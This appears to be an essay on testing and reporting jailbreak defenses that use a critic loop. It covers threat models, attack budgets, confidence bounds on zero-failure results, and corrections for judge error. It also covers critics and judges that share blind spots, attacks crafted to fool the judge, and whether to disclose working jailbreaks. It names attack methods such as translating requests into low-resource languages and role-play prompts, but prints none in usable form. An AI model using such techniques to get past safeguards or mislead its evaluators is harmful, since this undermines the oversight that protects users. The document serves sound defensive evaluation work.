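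When a defense's rules change with use, as MetaSC's do, a test should specify who can influence them. Croce and colleagues faced a similar problem with defenses that process images in batches, and considered both attackers who control one image in the batch and attackers who control all of them. Similarly, a test of a loop should have the attacker supply every conversation if the rule is private, and a small fraction of the traffic, say 1%, if the rule is shared with ordinary users. The attacker's earlier conversations count toward the query budget. Only the full-access tester can read the current rule, while the outsiders know the original rule and the method for updating it.

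The tester also has to restore the same saved rule before each goal. Otherwise, the attacks on the first goal would train the defense tested on the second, and the success rate would depend partly on the order of the goals.

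## How to report the result

The same attack on the same loop can succeed on 5% of attempts and 64% of goals if the attacker gets 20 attempts at each goal. A report needs enough detail for readers to tell which rate it gives and to judge whether a low rate comes from a good defense or a weak attack.

### What belongs in the report

| Item | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Threat model, including any control over stored rules | The result applies only to those attackers |
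| Harmful goals and the definition of success | Some test requests are harmless, and some "successes" are useless answers |
| Every attack tried, including abandoned ones | Shows where the testers looked and where they didn't |
| Budget in queries, model calls, money and working hours | Surviving 40 queries is weaker evidence than surviving 40,000 |
| Success per goal and per attempt, as counts | Lets readers work out the uncertainty and the effect of retries |
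| The undefended model under the same attack, and with equal compute | Separates the loop's contribution from the model's own |
| Over-refusal and damage to harmless answers, at the same settings | No attack succeeds against a loop that refuses everything |
| Model calls, delay and price per request | Shows whether anyone could afford to run the loop |
| The judge's error rates on this loop's answers | A judge's mistakes can hide failures or invent them |
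| Dates and versions of models, prompts and thresholds | Providers change their models without notice |

Testers should settle the first two rows before they run anything. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps. The developer first writes down a requirement, such as preventing users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model's help, and the attackers it covers. The developer then describes the safeguards, gathers evidence, plans regular retests, and argues in writing that the evidence and the plan are enough. A developer who writes the requirement last can choose one that the loop happens to meet. The full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, includes a template for developers.

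The goals need checking too. *Comparison requires valid measurement* examined a published set of 160 "harmful" requests and found some that any model could reasonably answer, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Complying would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities.

One line is often enough for each abandoned attack, stating what it targeted, how many queries it used, its best result and why the tester stopped. Tramèr and colleagues also described the initial hypotheses and experiments that preceded their final attack on each defense. Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table of varied attacks, each carefully adapted to the defense, to a long table of near-duplicates.

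A report has to compare the defense loop with the undefended model under the same attack. For example, Brown and colleagues' critic for Llama-2 looks nearly useless if the defended and undefended versions are attacked with different suffixes, but not if they are attacked with the same one.

Comparing the loop with the drafting model at equal compute matters because the loop makes several model calls for each answer. In the chemistry tutor example, the full-access tester achieved 61 of 100 goals against the original critic. Suppose the same tester achieves 85 against the drafting model alone, so the loop seems to have prevented 24. If the tester achieves only 62 when the drafting model reasons long enough to use as much compute as the loop, nearly all the benefit came from the extra compute, and the company could drop the critic.

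### Count a goal as lost if any attack achieves it

Suppose two attacks each achieve 30 of 100 goals. If they achieve different goals, the loop has lost 60, but a report that quotes only the best attack gives 30. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask for the best attack on each example before averaging. With $s_i(a)$ as the chance that attack $a$ achieves goal $i$, and $T$ as the set of attacks tested,

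$$
\max_{a\in T}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i(a)\ \le\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{a\in T}s_i(a).
$$

The right-hand side is closer to what a determined attacker can do, because nobody has to use the same method for every goal.

This way of counting also includes every lucky draw and every mistake by the judge. A tester can catch the mistakes by having a person read the winning answer for each lost goal. To measure luck, the tester can send the winning prompt another 20 times and report how often it works. A goal still counts as lost if the attack succeeded by luck, since the attacker may need only one answer, but readers should know whether the attack works once in 800 tries or every time.

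### What no failures in 52 cases can rule out

MetaSC got a perfect score with one of its models on 52 attacks. If each attack succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that all 52 fail is $(1-p)^{52}$. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$
p_{\text{upper}} = 1-0.05^{1/52} \approx 5.6\%.
$$

If the true rate were higher than this, a perfect score would turn up less than one time in twenty. (Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer.) At a rate of 5.6%, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is

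$$
1-(1-0.056)^{20} \approx 68\%.
$$

A defense can therefore score perfectly on 52 cases and still usually fail against an attacker who tries 20 times. To get the upper bound on the failure rate per attempt below 1%, a tester needs 299 cases without a failure. To get the upper bound on the chance of any failure in 20 attempts below 5%, the tester needs about 1,170.

The calculation works for over-refusal too. Zhao and colleagues found no false positives among 150 borderline requests, so the true rate could still be as high as about 2%. When there are a few failures instead of none, *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defenses, uses the Wilson interval because the usual formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. For one success in 100 cases, the usual formula gives −1% to 3%, while the Wilson interval gives 0.2% to 5.4%.

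All these bounds apply only to attacks drawn in the same way as the ones tested, not to new kinds of attack that an attacker might design. They also assume independent cases, so 100 attempts at each of ten goals don't count as 1,000 cases.

### Attempts are rarely independent

The 68% assumes that every goal is equally hard. If goal $i$ has its own success probability $p_i$ on each attempt, the expected share of goals lost after $K$ attempts is

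$$
1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)^K .
$$

A test with one attempt per goal can't show how often the defense loop fails against repeated attempts. Suppose the average attack success rate is 5.6%. If every goal has that same chance on each attempt, 20 attempts per goal will succeed on about 68% of the goals. If the attack always succeeds on 5.6% of the goals and never on the rest, the rate stays at 5.6% however many times the attacker tries.

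*Comparison requires valid measurement* shows the effect in experiments that drew 49 answers to each of 100 harmful prompts from two Llama 2 models at many sampling settings. The average success rate per answer stayed near 20% at most settings. But the share of prompts with at least one success rose at higher temperatures, which make sampling more random, because more prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

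An attacker who learns from failure, as the attackers in Jain and colleagues' experiments did, can succeed more often than any formula based on first attempts would predict. The defense can also change between attempts. MetaSC can rewrite its rule after every case, so even its 52 cases aren't fully independent.

Plotting goals lost against queries used avoids most of these assumptions. One loop might lose 10 goals in the first 50 queries and 60 by the 800th, while another loses 25 early and none after that. The first loop is better for a service that closes suspicious accounts quickly, and the second is better against someone with a private copy. A curve that is still rising at the end also shows that the testers stopped too soon.

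Budgets can reverse a comparison completely. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, an attack that rewrites its prompts beat a fiction-based template by 32 percentage points on Vicuna, when it could draw up to 25 answers per goal and the template only one. With a limit of five answers each, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. (The change also cut it from five parallel searches to one, so the answer limit may not explain the whole reversal.)

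For a deployed service, the time an attacker spends may be more informative than the number of queries. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose plotting how many harmful requests each attacker gets answered against the hours spent evading the safeguards. They grade each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the unprotected model. Instead of banning a tester's account, they add to the tester's hours the estimated time a real attacker would need to get a new one.

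They then convert the curve into risk. Suppose an attacker needs $r$ answers, could use $Q$ a day without safeguards, and spends $E(r)$ days getting around them. With $P(t)$ as the chance of completing the harmful project within $t$ days,

$$
P_{\text{protected}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=P_{\text{unprotected}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).
$$

An attacker who needs 100 answers and can get 10 a day would take 10 days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards adds 30 days, the attacker needs 40 days in total, and the developer has to estimate how many people would give up before then. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with very uncertain inputs, but it shows what a developer would need to know before deciding that a particular delay is long enough.

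### When the judge is wrong

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% when a check for stock refusal phrases scored the answers, but 2.7% when a language model with detailed scoring instructions did. The researchers also read 50 of Vicuna's answers and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

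A tester who knows a judge's error rates can correct for them. Let $\alpha$ be the true share of harmful answers, $t$ the share of harmful answers that the judge recognizes, and $f$ the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The judge then flags a share $m = t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$ on average, and solving for $\alpha$ gives

$$
\alpha = \frac{m-f}{t-f}.
$$

Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful answers and 5% of harmless ones, and it flags 60 of a defense loop's answers to 1,000 different goals. The corrected rate of harmful answers is $(0.06-0.05)/(0.90-0.05)$, or about 1.2%, so most of the 60 flags were probably mistakes.

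The judge's error rates are estimates too. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides an interval that includes this uncertainty. If the tester had estimated the error rates from 50 harmful and 200 harmless answers labeled by people, the 95% interval would run from 0% to about 5%. Treating them as exact would give a misleading upper limit of about 3%.

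Retries increase the chance of a false alarm. If a loop gives 20 harmless answers to each goal, the same judge will flag at least one answer for 64% of the goals, assuming its mistakes are independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had people check 6,642 answers to jailbreaks that an automated judge had called harmful. By the paper's counts, they agreed with the judge on only 1,437, though its text swaps the two percentages, apparently by mistake. Four other judges often did little better than chance on these answers, but the sample left out the easy refusals that judges usually get right. It also left out everything the first judge had called safe, so it can't be used to estimate how many successful attacks that judge missed.

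The correction needs the judge's error rates for the defended and undefended models separately, because a rewritten answer may look quite different from a draft. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example in which the true attack success rate is 50% on two systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises testers to justify using the same error rates for several models.

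### A critic and judge with the same blind spots

Suppose a loop blocks harmful answers, and a test produces 1,000 harmful drafts. The critic misses 100, which reach the user, so the true failure rate is 10%. The judge would also miss 100 of the 1,000 drafts if it saw them all. If its mistakes are independent of the critic's, it catches 90 of the 100 that reached the user, and the measured rate is 9%.

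Now suppose that the critic also missed 80 of the judge's 100 misses. The judge then catches only 20 of the harmful answers that reach users, and the measured rate falls to 2%. Correcting for the judge's overall miss rate of 10% raises this only to 2.2%, because the judge recognizes 90% of all harmful drafts but only 20% of those that get past this critic. A tester who measured the judge on answers that had passed the critic would correct with 20% instead and get the true rate of 10%.

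Using a different model as the judge may not make its errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models improve. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even specialized decision models made errors in the same places as language models. These studies didn't test critics under attack, but they make independent errors a poor default assumption.

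Agreement between the critic and the judge doesn't show that an answer is safe. As *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, when models consistently make the same errors, there is no contradiction to detect. Human reviewers should therefore read a random sample of the answers that both models passed. If 80 of 1,000 such answers were harmful, a sample of 50 would contain at least one harmful answer about 98% of the time.

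The attack can also fool the judge directly. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that judges can still be manipulated, and that the choice of model and instructions makes a large difference. Text written to deceive the critic might therefore lead the judge to record a successful attack as a failure. Giving the judge the plainly stated harmful goal and the final answer, without the attacker's prompt, removes one way for such text to reach it.

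### Checking that the attack works

The warning signs that exposed failing attacks on image classifiers have rough equivalents for text:

| Check | Likely problem if the loop or attack fails it |
|---|---|
| Send the plain request as often as the attack sends queries. The attack should achieve more goals. | The search adds nothing to luck |
| Compare attackers goal by goal. The full-access tester should achieve every goal that an outsider does. | The tester left out methods that work |
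| Double the budget. The result should hardly change. | The search stopped too early |
| Make the critic approve everything. Success should come close to the undefended model's rate. | Something other than the criticism is stopping the attack |
| Fix the random draws. The attack should become easier. | The attack can't beat even one known version of the loop |
| Try a new attack on a defense with known weaknesses. | The attack may not work on anything |
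| Give the judge a known harmful answer in the loop's usual format. | The judge is missing successful attacks |

Repeating the unaltered request is a surprisingly hard baseline to beat. *Comparison requires valid measurement* sampled 50 answers to each unaltered request from Llama 2 7B at a high temperature and succeeded on 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same model and requests had reached 88%, with a slightly different judge. Carlini and colleagues warn against treating their longer checklist as necessary or sufficient, and the same warning applies to this table.

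### Independent attackers and held-out attacks

Clymer and colleagues would hire attackers for their skill and pay them for successful attacks. The attackers should own no shares in the developer and have at least as much access as the people they stand in for. The developer shouldn't train the safeguards on the attackers' queries, except through the same patching it uses in normal service, because the defense could otherwise become good at stopping those particular attackers.

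Designers can overfit a defense without training a model. If they adjust a critic's wording until it stops a list of attacks, then report the result on the same list, the result mostly measures how well the wording fits that list. A colleague can hide one family of attacks and some of the attack goals from them until the loop is final. Those attacks are still a fixed set, so a new team should also get time to adapt its attacks to the finished loop.

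In 2019, Carlini and colleagues counted only about one independent re-test for every ten papers proposing a defense. One obstacle was the work of rebuilding defenses, which took the researchers in the 2018 study of obfuscated gradients five times as long as attacking them. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask designers to release their code and trained models, along with a one-line command that runs the complete defense.

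### What to publish and what to hold back

Publishing a working jailbreak for a popular service might help someone do harm, which is rarely true of publishing the code for an image classifier. Secrecy also has drawbacks, because other people can't check the result and the same weakness may exist elsewhere. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that outside researchers need effective ways to report what they find. It describes how an alleged jailbreak limited to cyberattacks led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch.

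I think testers can publish most of what readers need without publishing the attacks. The loop's code, the critic's instructions, the scoring rules, the budgets and the result for each goal carry fairly little risk, especially when the loop uses open models. Testers can send the prompts that beat a live service to its developer and to a few outside reviewers who confirm that the prompts work. The AI Security Institute recommends giving the full justification to relevant third parties and considering a redacted version for the public. An attack program is a harder case because it may work on services the testers never tried. They could release it with harmless practice goals, though a capable attacker could replace those.

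### "Harder to evaluate" is a real objection

A designer could follow all this advice and still be unable to show that a loop is safe. Rando and colleagues argue that harm in free text is partly subjective, that nobody can list every attack, and that commercial models change without notice. Human labels don't fully solve the problem of subjectivity, because non-experts struggle to tell whether bomb-making instructions would work. Success rates with decimal places may therefore give a false impression of precision.

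They propose studying narrower problems with exact definitions. A tester could put a random password in the prompt, instruct the loop not to reveal it in any answer, and search each answer for the exact string. This test needs no judge, and other researchers can repeat it exactly. But success on a narrow problem may not carry over to broader ones, just as longer reasoning helped OpenAI's models with arithmetic but not with freely reworded harmful requests.

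Rando and colleagues also mention the opposing view that jailbreaks may be conceptually simpler than adversarial images, because the defender only has to prevent a behavior, whatever the context. This argument is most convincing for harms that are easy to recognize, and much less convincing when the same request could be legitimate from one person and criminal from another.

A report can include both kinds of test, with the exact result kept separate from the looser one. Testers should also save every answer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* notes that mistakes in counting and judging are often impossible to correct without detailed records. If the answers are saved, someone with a better judge can rescore an old test even after the provider has withdrawn the model.

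### An overclaimed result, rewritten

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* has a good model for a cautious claim: "no universal jailbreak found below an estimated $14,000". It states the type of attack and the budget, and leaves open what an attacker might find with a larger budget.

MetaSC's score of 1.00 on Hermes-3 405B invites a much stronger claim, such as "MetaSC makes the model immune to jailbreaks". A defensible version would be:

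> In a test of Hermes-3 405B with MetaSC on 52 role-play attacks, none adapted to the defense loop, Llama-Guard-3 judged every final answer safe, compared with 81% when the model had only a safety prompt. If the cases are independent, this result is compatible with a success rate of up to 5.6% per attempt for similar attacks, before allowing for judge error. It sets no upper limit on the success rate of attackers who know about the loop.
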